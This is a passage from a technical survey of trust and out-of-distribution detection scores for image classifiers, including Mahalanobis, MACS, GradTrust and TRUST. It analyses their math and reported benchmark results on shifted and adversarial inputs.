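
where $\hat{H}_c$ is what remains of class $c$ after filtering and $d$ is the distance to its nearest example. A ratio above 1 means that the predicted class is the nearest one. A ratio below 1 means that another class is nearer, which is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

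Jiang and colleagues prove a link between this ratio and the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which always picks the most probable class for an input, so no classifier makes fewer errors on average. The main condition is that distance must be informative about class. There has to be a margin $\gamma$ such that, whenever an input's distance to the dense region of class $i$ is less than $1-\gamma$ times its distance to that of class $j$, class $i$ is more probable than class $j$. With enough training data, and leaving out correction terms that shrink as the data grow, the theorem then gives

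$$\xi(x) < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network disagrees with the optimal classifier},$$

$$\xi(x) > \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network agrees with it}.$$

With a $\gamma$ of 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem gives no guarantee for ratios between them. If the ratio is below 0.8, some other class is close enough to be more probable than the predicted one, so the optimal classifier would not have chosen the predicted class. If the ratio is above 1.25, the predicted class is close enough to be more probable than every other class.

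The remaining conditions ensure that the filtered examples estimate each class's dense region well. Each class must lie mostly on a smooth surface of lower dimension than the input space, so that the estimation error depends on the surface's dimension rather than the number of pixels. The share of stray noise in each class must be smaller than $\alpha$. The density must also change regularly at the edge of the dense region, and every class must have a nonzero probability of occurring.

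Agreement with the optimal classifier does not guarantee a correct answer, because the optimal classifier may also be wrong when an image is ambiguous. The theorem is of little use for OOD inputs, since the training distribution does not determine class probabilities where it has no mass.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well the ratio separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. On five low-dimensional benchmark datasets, with neural networks and two other kinds of classifier, it identified both more reliably than the classifier's own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as a neural network became more accurate. On image networks trained on MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10, it brought little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative. For the image tests, they skipped the filtering and used features from layers near the output. These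 features separate the classes in much the same way as the softmax probabilities, which may be why the ratio added so little.

### Relative distance on abnormal inputs

Three invented inputs show what a ratio of distances can and cannot detect:

| Input | Distance to nearest other class | Distance to predicted class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| OOD, about equally far from both classes | 11 | 10 | 1.1 |
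| OOD, far out on the predicted class's side | 150 | 50 | 3 |

The second input correctly gets a lower score than the clean one. The third gets the same score as the clean input, even though it is fifty times farther from its predicted class, because the score is a ratio of two distances and doesn't depend on their scale.

There is a limit to this failure. Let $d$ be the distance from the input to the nearest example of the predicted class, and let $s$ be the distance from that example to the nearest other class. By the triangle inequality,

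$$\xi(x) \le 1 + \frac{s}{d}.$$

The third case is therefore possible only if $s$ is at least 100. If the classes were only 4 apart, an input at a distance of 50 could score at most 1.08. As an input moves away without limit, the bound approaches 1. The maximum probability of a ReLU network usually approaches 1 too, but on that scale 1 means complete confidence. The ratio is most misleading for OOD inputs that lie beyond a well-separated class at a distance comparable to the gaps between classes.

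In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) tested the ratio on real OOD inputs by giving a network trained on MNIST pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The clothing had significantly lower ratios than the test digits (p < 0.01). The network often classified a shirt as an eight with a softmax probability of about 99%, so the ratio indicated a problem that the probability did not. Delaney and colleagues also sorted the images with the *local outlier factor*, which compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours. The average ratio was 0.971 for the images this method marked as outliers and 1.319 for the others.

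These results support the usual order, but only for inputs that look nothing like digits. Delaney and colleagues do not report an AUROC, and with thousands of images a significance test can detect a gap too small to be useful.

For adversarial inputs, the score depends on whether distance is measured in pixels or in features. Suppose a clean image of a cat is 1 away from the nearest cat and 3 away from the nearest dog, both in pixel space and in last-layer features. The ratio of its distance from the other class to its distance from the predicted class is then 3 in either space. An attacker shifts the image by 0.2 in pixel space, and the network now classifies it as a dog. The image is still at most 1.2 from the nearest cat and at least 2.8 from the nearest dog, so its pixel ratio is at most $1.2/2.8 \approx 0.43$. But its last-layer features must have moved to the dogs' side, because they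 determine the classification. If they are now 1 away from the nearest dog and 6 away from the nearest cat, the feature ratio is 6, and the adversarial image appears twice as trustworthy as the clean one.

Measuring distance in pixels is a poor alternative, because pixel distance is a weak guide to the class of a photograph. Jiang and colleagues found that the ratio generally works better in later layers, but attacks aimed at changing the network's answer also alter those layers most.

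The closest test of these scores on adversarial images is indirect. Delaney and colleagues studied *counterfactual explanations*, altered images that show a user what would have changed the network's answer. One technique for making them often produces adversarial images. When they applied it to digits that the network had misread, the altered images had almost the same ratios as the originals. If an image barely changes and the answer switches between its two nearest classes, the ratio becomes its reciprocal, so it can stay almost the same only if it was already near 1, which is plausible for misread digits. The alterations also corrected the network's answers, so this is weak evidence about attacks on images that the network had classified correctly.

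### The Mahalanobis score

An absolute distance would tell the input at 50 from the clean one at 1. In 2018, Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score of this kind that does not need to store the training examples. They calculate the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how examples spread around their class average. The score is

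$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of features that the last layer receives. Without the minus sign, the expression is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures each direction in units of its usual spread. The highest possible score is 0, for an input exactly at a class average.

Take two features and two classes, with averages at (0, 0) and (6, 0). Suppose examples spread with a standard deviation of 2 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second. The last column below gives a simplified Jiang ratio that uses ordinary distances to the class averages:

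| Features of the input | Mahalanobis score | Ratio of ordinary distances |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | −1 | 2.0 |
| (3, 0) | −2.25 | 1.0 |
| (0, 2) | −16 | 3.2 |

The inputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the first class in ordinary distance. But (2, 0) is one standard deviation away along a feature that varies a lot, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away along a feature that hardly varies. Of the three inputs, (0, 2) is by far the most unusual by the Mahalanobis score but the most trustworthy by the ratio. The input at (3, 0) is halfway between the classes, so it is hard to classify, which the ratio reflects, but its features are not very unusual.

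The choice of Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance comes from a connection to softmax. Under that model, the log-density of the features for class $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f \;+\; \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c .$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities. The rest is linear in the features, like the logits of a softmax classifier. The cancelled term grows when features move far from every class, so the Mahalanobis score can fall while the softmax probabilities look normal.

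Gaussian features lead to softmax probabilities, but a softmax classifier can also work with features that follow many other distributions, and Lee and colleagues claim only that trained features might be Gaussian. In support, they show that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as using softmax.

They add two refinements. One nudges every input slightly in the direction that raises its score before measuring it, the reverse of an adversarial alteration, because this tends to widen the gap between clean and OOD inputs. The other calculates a score at several layers and adds them up with weights from a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns to separate clean from abnormal inputs. Both need examples of abnormal inputs. Lee and colleagues tested each version on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers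 as the OOD data:

| Score | Fitted on house numbers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | No | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | Yes | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | No | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis, nudged input | Yes | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | Yes | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis, both | Yes | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The plain score improves on maximum probability, but most of the fall in FPR95 comes from the versions that had seen house numbers in advance. To find out how much this matters, Lee and colleagues also fitted the full method on adversarial images from the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, without any OOD images:

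| Clean data | OOD data | Maximum probability | Mahalanobis, fitted on the OOD data | Mahalanobis, fitted on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.772 | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 0.758 | 0.982 | 0.823 |

The method still outperforms maximum probability, but on CIFAR-100 the AUROC drops by 0.10 to 0.16. The figures in the last column are the better guide for an engineer who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect.

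For their main tests on adversarial images, Lee and colleagues fitted the detector on such images. On the CIFAR-10 network, a detector fitted and tested on the same attack reached AUROCs of 0.996 for BIM (a many-step attack), 0.958 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.916 for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. A detector fitted only on the one-step attack still worked on these three, though much less well on DeepFool, with AUROCs of 0.989, 0.939 and 0.781. On a network for house numbers, the same change in fitting lowered the AUROC for DeepFool from 0.957 to 0.722.

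Lee and colleagues also calculated the plain score at one layer at a time, without fitting it on abnormal images. Scores from earlier layers often separated clean inputs from abnormal ones, including DeepFool images, better than scores from the last layer did. This fits the cat example, in which the attack had moved the last-layer features into the wrong class. An altered image can have last-layer features that resemble the wrong class while its features in earlier layers are still abnormal.

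The multi-layer Mahalanobis score can fail badly when it is fitted on one kind of OOD image and tested on another. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, retested the score on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, after training it further on CIFAR-100. The OOD images were scenes from Places365. The single-layer score reached an AUROC of 0.97, and the multi-layer version fitted on scenes reached 0.99. When they fitted it on house numbers instead, the AUROC for scenes was 0.03, so nearly every scene scored higher than nearly every clean image. A logistic regression can give a layer a negative weight, which would make distance from the training data raise an input's score. That may have happened here, since reversing the single-layer score would also give an AUROC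 of 0.03.

### Neighbours, similarity and streams of inputs

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. As Capelli and colleagues describe it, the method finds the training examples whose features are nearest to the input's at several layers and scores the prediction by how many of them share the predicted class. Like the Jiang ratio, this count ignores absolute distance. An input far from all the training data still has ten nearest neighbours, and all ten may belong to the predicted class. Scoring by the distance to the tenth neighbour would take absolute distance into account.

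*TRUST-LAPSE: An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) multiplies a Mahalanobis distance by a score based on the angle between the input's features and those of a sample of training examples. The product is a mistrust score, so higher values mean less trust. The method gives each class its own covariance matrix and uses no abnormal examples. With CIFAR-10 as the clean data and house numbers as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.814 in the results table (the abstract gives 0.841), against 0.775 for the best alternative. On recordings of spoken words, it was 0.739 against 0.680.

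The speech experiment also tested whether a score depends on the content of a recording or on its source. The network had learned spoken digits from one dataset and could also recognise digits from a second, so Bhaskhar and colleagues counted both sets of digits as trustworthy and only other words as OOD. When they counted the second set of digits as OOD instead, the AUROC of maximum probability rose from 0.621 to 0.818, while that of TRUST-LAPSE fell from 0.739 to 0.506. Maximum probability had been low for the new recordings even when their content was familiar, whereas the trust score based on feature distances mostly had not, at least in this network.

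A second stage compares the mistrust scores in a sliding window of 25 images, or 50 recordings, with those in a window of training examples, using a statistical test for whether one group tends to score higher. The error was below 20% in over 90% of simulated streams whose source changed from time to time. This stage is better suited to detecting that a camera has moved to a new location than to judging one strange image in an otherwise normal stream, where the other images in the window dominate the result.

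### MACS and the path through the layers

The DeepFool results suggest comparing what happens at different layers, and *MACS* (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring) does this without being fitted on abnormal examples. Capelli and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. **Compress.** A layer's features can have over a million values. MACS keeps only the few directions in a layer's input that most affect its output, which it finds from the layer's weights by singular value decomposition, a standard way of ranking the directions that a matrix amplifies.
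2. **Cluster.** It groups the compressed features of the training images with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. A new input then receives a membership in each cluster, and the memberships add up to 1.
3. **Map clusters to classes.** For every cluster, MACS records what share of its training images belongs to each class. If an input belongs 80% to a cluster that is 90% cats and 20% to a cluster that is 30% cats, the layer's estimate for "cat" is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$.
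4. **Compare.** The estimates from all layers form a table with one row per class and one column per layer. For each class, MACS adds up the tables of training images that the network classified correctly and confidently, and rescales each column to sum to 1. The trust score is the cosine similarity between a new input's table and the typical table for the predicted class, which is 1 when the two have the same proportions.

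A small invented network with three layers and two classes, cat and dog, shows what the comparison picks up. The table gives the estimate for "cat" at each layer, and the estimate for "dog" is the remainder:

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | MACS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | |
| Clean image of a cat | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Altered dog, classified as a cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

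At the third layer, the altered dog image looks more like a typical cat than the clean image does. The earlier layers reveal the alteration because their estimates still favour "dog".

MACS memberships add up to 1 even when an input is far from every cluster, just as softmax probabilities do, so MACS does not measure absolute distance either. An unfamiliar input scores low only if its estimates across the layers differ from the usual pattern for the predicted class.

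Capelli and colleagues tested the method on ViT-B/16 and on VGG16, an older convolutional network with 16 layers, both trained further on CIFAR-100. The networks classified 86.64% and 77.00% of the clean test images correctly. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, about 0.03 of the pixel range, and the test included only attacks that had changed a correct answer. PGD is a many-step attack similar to BIM. The table gives AUROCs, with "Mah." for the single-layer Mahalanobis score:

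| Compared with clean images | VGG16: MACS | VGG16: max. prob. | VGG16: Mah. | ViT-B/16: MACS | ViT-B/16: max. prob. | ViT-B/16: Mah. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD: Places365 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| OOD: house numbers | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attack: BIM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Attack: PGD | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
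| Attack: Carlini-Wagner | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Attack: DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The gain over maximum probability comes almost entirely from BIM and PGD. These attacks make the network highly confident in the wrong answer, whereas Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, with the study's settings, stop just past the decision boundary. Comparing layers added little for OOD images. On VGG16, Feature Squeezing, a stability-based method, beat MACS on three of the four attacks.

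Maximum probability had the higher AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on clean images, at 0.87 against 0.83 on VGG16 and 0.90 against 0.87 on ViT-B/16. The single-layer Mahalanobis score reached only 0.46 on VGG16 and 0.72 on ViT-B/16. This makes sense because an image halfway between two classes can have quite ordinary features, like the input at (3, 0).

Nobody knows in advance whether the next input will be a hard clean image, an OOD image or an attack, so Capelli and colleagues fixed one threshold per method. They set it to accept 95% of the correctly classified clean images, then measured the share of all other inputs it accepted. MACS accepted an average of 60% on VGG16 and 53% on ViT-B/16, compared with 63% and 60% for maximum probability. MACS accepted the most, about 80%, at the mildest level of image corruption. Many of those images may well have been classified correctly,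 so accepting them isn't always a mistake. It also accepted 77% of the BIM images on VGG16, all of which were misclassified.

### Unusual features and membership of another distribution

Distance scores rest on the assumption that inputs from another distribution produce unusual features. Li and colleagues argue that an OOD input can have ordinary features if the network never learned to detect what makes it different, and that a rare clean input can have unusual ones.

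They illustrate the problem with a single number per input. Clean values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values come from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The Mahalanobis score for this model is $-x^2$, which gives the value 1 a score of −1 and the value −3 a score of −9. Yet 1 is equally likely under both distributions, while −3 is almost 3,000 times more likely under the clean one. The score has an AUROC of 0.86, even though it is based on the exact clean distribution. The score $-x$, which ranks smaller numbers as more trustworthy, reaches 0.92, but only because the OOD distribution is centred to the right of the clean one. If it were centred on −2, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.08, so the best score depends on the OOD distribution.

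The same difficulty appears in real features, where many directions are irrelevant to a given kind of OOD input. For four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used an OOD dataset to choose the directions that made the Mahalanobis score best at detecting it, and kept only those. This raised the AUROC by over 0.10 on average. For one of the networks, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals.

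Using the measured covariance matrix can make OOD detection worse. Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance, which uses this matrix, worked better than Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues, working with the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. OOD detection improved, even though the model fitted the clean data less well at every step.

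They also trained linear classifiers on clean and OOD features together, and treated the remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based score. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier has a flat boundary, while the Mahalanobis score has curved ones and could in principle separate groups that the linear classifier cannot. The remaining error shows that the separation is difficult, but it is not a strict limit.

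In one of their simplest examples, they trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, where it reached 95% accuracy, and then gave it dogs. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 0.537, so a clean image outscored a dog in only about 54 of every 100 pairs. In a plot of the features, the dogs overlap almost entirely with the cats. The pixels contain the information needed to separate them, since networks trained on all ten classes tell most cats from dogs. Training did not require this network to extract that information, because fur and a face were enough to distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck.

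The example supports the claim that OOD inputs can have ordinary features. It also shows that the score fails to indicate correctness as well as conformity, since it ranks dogs level with clean images even though every answer the network gives for a dog is wrong. The Jiang ratio would presumably do no better with the same features, because a dog whose features lie among those of the cats is close to its predicted class and far from the other two.

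The dogs are a deliberately hard case, however. The same kind of score reached 0.97 on scenes with ViT-B/16, which shows that other OOD inputs do produce unusual features. The example also doesn't test the earlier layers, which may still contain differences between dogs and cats that the last features have lost, as they did for some of the OOD and adversarial images in the work of Lee and colleagues. Using those differences would require choosing which layers and directions to count, and without any examples of dogs, the clean data may not be enough to make that choice.

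## Scores taken from stability under small changes

Some trust scores measure how much a network's output changes after a small change to its input or weights. The reasoning is that training fits the network closely to the training data, so its output on that data should change little, while its output on unfamiliar inputs may change more.

*Feature squeezing*, one of the simplest examples, removes detail from an image, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels or blurring slightly, and compares the softmax probabilities before and after. A large difference means low trust. With 8 levels per colour instead of 256, neighbouring levels are about 36 steps apart. Rounding to these levels removes an adversarial change of 8 steps from roughly four in five colour values, but enlarges the change in the rest. Feature squeezing beat MACS on three of four attacks in the VGG16 test by Capelli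 and colleagues.

### Probabilistic trust intervals

Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, change the weights instead of the input. They turn one trained network into many slightly different copies and measure how far the copies disagree. Each weight $\mu_i$ gets an interval $[\mu_i - \gamma_i, \mu_i + \gamma_i]$, and the method makes a copy by drawing a new value for every weight from a bell curve around the original:

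$$\tilde{\mu} = \mu + \sigma \circ \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The half-width $\gamma$ is three times $\sigma$, so nearly all the drawn values fall inside the interval, most of them close to the original weight.

The original weights stay fixed while a short round of training on clean data adjusts the widths. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(D, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(D \mid \tilde{\mu})\big] + \pi_1 s^2 - \pi_2 \log \sigma .$$

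The expectation is the ordinary classification loss on the data $D$, averaged over copies, and it keeps the copies accurate. $s^2$ is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities across copies, so it penalises disagreement on clean inputs. These two terms alone could shrink every interval to zero, making all the copies identical. The term $-\pi_2 \log \sigma$ prevents this because it grows without limit as an interval shrinks to zero. A weight that hardly affects clean outputs can therefore keep a fairly wide interval, and the copies may then disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

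To explain why the copies should disagree more on OOD inputs, Singh and Mishra approximate how a weight change $\Delta\mu$ alters the network's error:

$$\Delta \mathcal{E} \approx g^{\top} \Delta\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\mu^{\top} H\, \Delta\mu$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the error and $H$ describes the error's curvature. Training makes $g$ small on clean data but not necessarily elsewhere. In a small network trained on MNIST, $\Delta\mathcal{E}$ stayed near zero for most digits and spread over a much larger range for pictures of clothing. This supports the idea but does not prove it, because the error depends on a correct label and no digit is the correct label for a shirt.

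The trust score itself is a *measure of agreement*, $M$. For each class $k$, let $\alpha_k$ be the average probability across copies and $\beta_k$ its standard deviation. Then

$$M = \frac{1}{\sum_k \beta_k^2 / \alpha_k} + \frac{1}{-\sum_k \alpha_k \log \alpha_k} .$$

The left fraction grows as the copies agree more closely, and the right one grows as their average becomes more confident. Three invented cases with two classes show how the fractions compare:

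| Average probabilities | Deviation of each | Agreement fraction | Confidence fraction | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.02 | 225 | 3.1 | 228 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.002 | 62,500 | 1.4 | 62,501 |

The method should produce a value like $M$ = 228 for a clean input and one like 7.5 for an unfamiliar input. Dividing by $\alpha_k$ gives extra weight to disagreement about classes that the network scores low. In the top row, the class at 0.1 accounts for nine tenths of the sum. The bottom row shows a weakness. If every copy returns almost exactly the same tie between two classes, $M$ is very large even though the network's output favors neither class.

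Singh and Mishra tested the score with two copies per input. The ensemble in this selection of their FPR95 results also had just two networks:

| Network | Clean data | OOD data | Maximum probability | Ensemble | Trust intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | MNIST | Clothing | 27.5% | 36.9% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten numerals | 58.9% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 70.7% | 83.0% | 64.4% |
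| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 70.2% | 69.7% | 68.7% |
| Small network | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 43.8% | 66.1% | 37.0% |
| Small network | House numbers | Handwritten numerals | 49.0% | 45.5% | 51.0% |
| Small network | House numbers | Gaussian noise | 20.0% | 60.7% | 1.6% |

Trust intervals beat maximum probability in eight of nine comparisons. The share of OOD images that the detector accepts falls sharply for clothing (from 27.48% to 12.46%) and for noise, which look nothing like the clean data. For CIFAR-100 photographs on DenseNet-100, a deeper network, it falls only from 70.18% to 68.71%.

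Some of the competing methods did suspiciously badly. For example, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 97% to 100% on CIFAR-100, worse than the 95% that random scores would give, so beating it in this test means little. The comparison with maximum probability is more useful because that score has no settings to get wrong.

A control experiment shows that the learned widths matter. Adding strong random noise to every weight of the MNIST network cut its accuracy from about 98% to about 10%. Weaker noise, with the same width for every weight, gave an FPR95 of about 55% on clothing, twice that of maximum probability. With learned widths, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for the house-number network and changed by less than 0.3 points for the other four. The method stores one extra number per weight and runs the network at least twice per input. Using five or ten copies barely changed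 the distribution of $M$ for clothing.

There is much less evidence on altered inputs. Singh and Mishra attacked each original network with FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and plotted histograms of $\log M$ for the clean and adversarial images. The adversarial peak lay at lower agreement than the clean peak and moved further from it as $\epsilon$ grew. They show similar histograms for images with Gaussian and speckle noise. They report no detection rate for either set, and many individual images can overlap even when two histograms have clearly separate peaks. The histograms also do not show how the score behaves under a many-step attack that makes the network certain of its wrong answer.

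### GradTrust and the last layer

GradTrust estimates the effect of changing the weights without making any copies. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, describe trust as a region around the weights within which changes leave the output alone. They estimate its size from the changes that the last layer would need in order to favour other answers:

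1. Run the image through the network and rank the logits.
2. Build a target list with a 1 for each of the ten most likely alternatives and a 0 for every other class, including the predicted one.
3. Calculate the squared error between the logits and this target, and its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights.
4. Calculate the variance of the gradient for each class, and divide the largest variance by the average for the likely alternatives.

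A high ratio means high trust. The method takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the network and a gradient for a single layer.

The gradients add less information than the description suggests. The last layer computes each logit as $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the feature vector. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}\, h .$$

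The gradient for every class is therefore the same vector $h$ multiplied by a number that depends only on the logits. The spread of $h$ appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels, so the ratio depends only on the logits.

Suppose there are two alternatives instead of ten, and the logits are 10, 3 and 2. The target is 0, 1 and 1, so the errors are 10, 2 and 1, and the variances are in the ratio 100:4:1. The score is 100 divided by 2.5, the mean of 4 and 1, which gives 40. Logits of 5, 4 and 2 would give 25 divided by 5, or 5. (The published formula squares the gradients before taking the variance, which moves these scores further apart, but $h$ cancels in the same way.) GradTrust compares the top logit with the next-highest logits, and it cannot separate two inputs that have the same logits.

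Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested how well the score identifies wrong answers on 50,000 clean ImageNet images. They sorted the images by score, plotted accuracy at each percentile and measured the area under the curve, where higher is better. The table gives four of the 14 networks. *Margin* is the gap between the predicted class and the next best, and GradNorm is an OOD score that measures the size of a gradient:

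| Network | Maximum probability | Margin | ODIN | GradNorm | GradTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 91.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 92.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 62.7 | 78.5 | 87.8 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.1 | 85.8 | 47.6 | 70.4 | 90.2 |

GradTrust had the largest area on nine of the 14 networks, and margin on the other five. On videos of human actions, GradTrust was best on three of five networks and slightly behind margin on the other two.

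Simple measures predicted errors better than many OOD scores did. Margin beat GradNorm on all 14 image networks and ODIN on 12. This fits what Krumpl and colleagues found with GRAM, another OOD score.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib also report strong results for negative log likelihood, but it is unclear how they computed it. The negative logarithm of the top softmax probability would rank images exactly as maximum probability does, yet the two measures have different areas in the results. The measure must be something else, such as a value taken from the raw logits or one that uses the correct label. If it uses the label, it cannot serve as a trust score for new inputs.

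Images with high softmax confidence and low GradTrust often had a wrong label, an ambiguous label such as "laptop" versus "notebook computer", or two labelled objects in view. Some of the "errors" the score detects are therefore faults in the labels. The study did not test OOD or adversarial inputs. An attack that pushes one wrong logit far above the others should raise GradTrust, by the same arithmetic that gave 40 in the example. The score also has no upper limit and its range differs between networks, so a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another.

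### TRUST and the most typical version of an image

The TRUST score alters the image in the direction opposite to an attack. Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, search for a small change $\Delta x$ that makes the network more certain of the answer $y$ it has already given:

$$\arg\min_{\Delta x} \; L(x + \Delta x, y) + \lambda \lVert \Delta x \rVert_1$$

The loss $L$ falls towards 0 as the probability of $y$ approaches 1, and the other term keeps the change small. The score is the cosine similarity between the last-layer features of the original and altered images. A score near 1 means the original image was already close to what the network treats as a typical member of the class.

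Harikumar and Rana treat the altered image as an estimate of the centre of the nearest cluster of training images. TRUST is therefore partly a distance score, with the altered image as its reference point. They argue that outputs are a noisy guide to trust because some weights are noisy, and that the angle between feature vectors is less affected. When the angle $\omega$ is small, taking its cosine shrinks an error in $\omega$ by a factor of about $\sin\omega$, but it also shrinks the difference between two small angles by about the same factor. Sorting images by cosine gives the same order as sorting them by angle, so taking the cosine cannot by itself prevent ranking errors. Any advantage has to come from a better estimate of the reference image.

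The main test measured accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images with the highest scores. The dropout score runs a network 50 times with random units switched off and takes the entropy of the average answer. LogitNorm is a training method that limits the size of the logits:

| Share of images kept | Dropout | TRUST | LogitNorm | LogitNorm with TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.0% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
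| 80% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Accuracy rises steadily as TRUST removes the lowest-scoring images, and TRUST gives a small gain even on a network trained with LogitNorm. But the networks differ in accuracy before any image is removed, so differences between the columns reflect the networks as well as the scores. The results also omit the ordinary network's maximum probability, the obvious baseline for judging whether the search is worth the extra computation.

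The search can take several seconds per image on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The standard setting is 10,000 search steps, but on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the top 80% of images was 98.0% after ten steps and 98.2% after the full search. A much faster version therefore looks feasible.

A network was tested on breast cancer tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, which is a covariate shift. It was right on 83.5% of the images overall and on 93.5% of the fifth with the highest TRUST scores, so the score was still useful for ranking the network's answers.

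Harikumar and Rana also scored corrupted CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the distribution of scores moved further from that of the training images. This could help an engineer judge whether a network still suits a whole batch of new images. The study reports no AUROC, so it does not give the probability that an image of a house number scores lower than a clean photograph.

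The paper also does not test adversarial inputs, and there is reason to expect the method to do poorly on them. If an attack has already pushed the probability of the wrong class close to 1, the loss is close to 0 and the search barely changes the image. The features then barely move, and the cosine stays near 1. Harikumar and Rana divide the logits by 5 during the search, which keeps the loss further from 0, but an attacker can offset this by producing larger logits. With logits of 0, 40 and 0, the probability of the wrong class is still 0.999 after the division.

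### TriScore

One response to these weaknesses is to combine several kinds of evidence. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) computes three mistrust scores from an existing image network without retraining it. A higher score means the input is more suspicious.

The *energy* branch subtracts each class's average logit on clean images from that class's logit, then uses the negative of the energy score defined earlier. The subtraction removes the advantage of classes that get large logits for any input.

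The *boundary* branch estimates how far the features are from a change of answer. It takes the margin $\Delta$ between the top logit and the average of the next four, and the gradient $g$ of that margin with respect to the features near the end of the network. The estimated squared distance is

$$d^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A margin of 4 gives a distance of 2 if the gradient has length 2, and a distance of 0.5 if it has length 8. The branch averages $-\log(d^2 + \varepsilon)$ over the original image, its mirror image and a central crop at 90% scale.

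If only a linear layer follows the features, $g$ depends only on which classes have the top five logits, so the boundary branch adds little to the margin. Averaged over four networks, its AUROC on ordinary OOD images was 0.845, compared with 0.840 for the margin alone.

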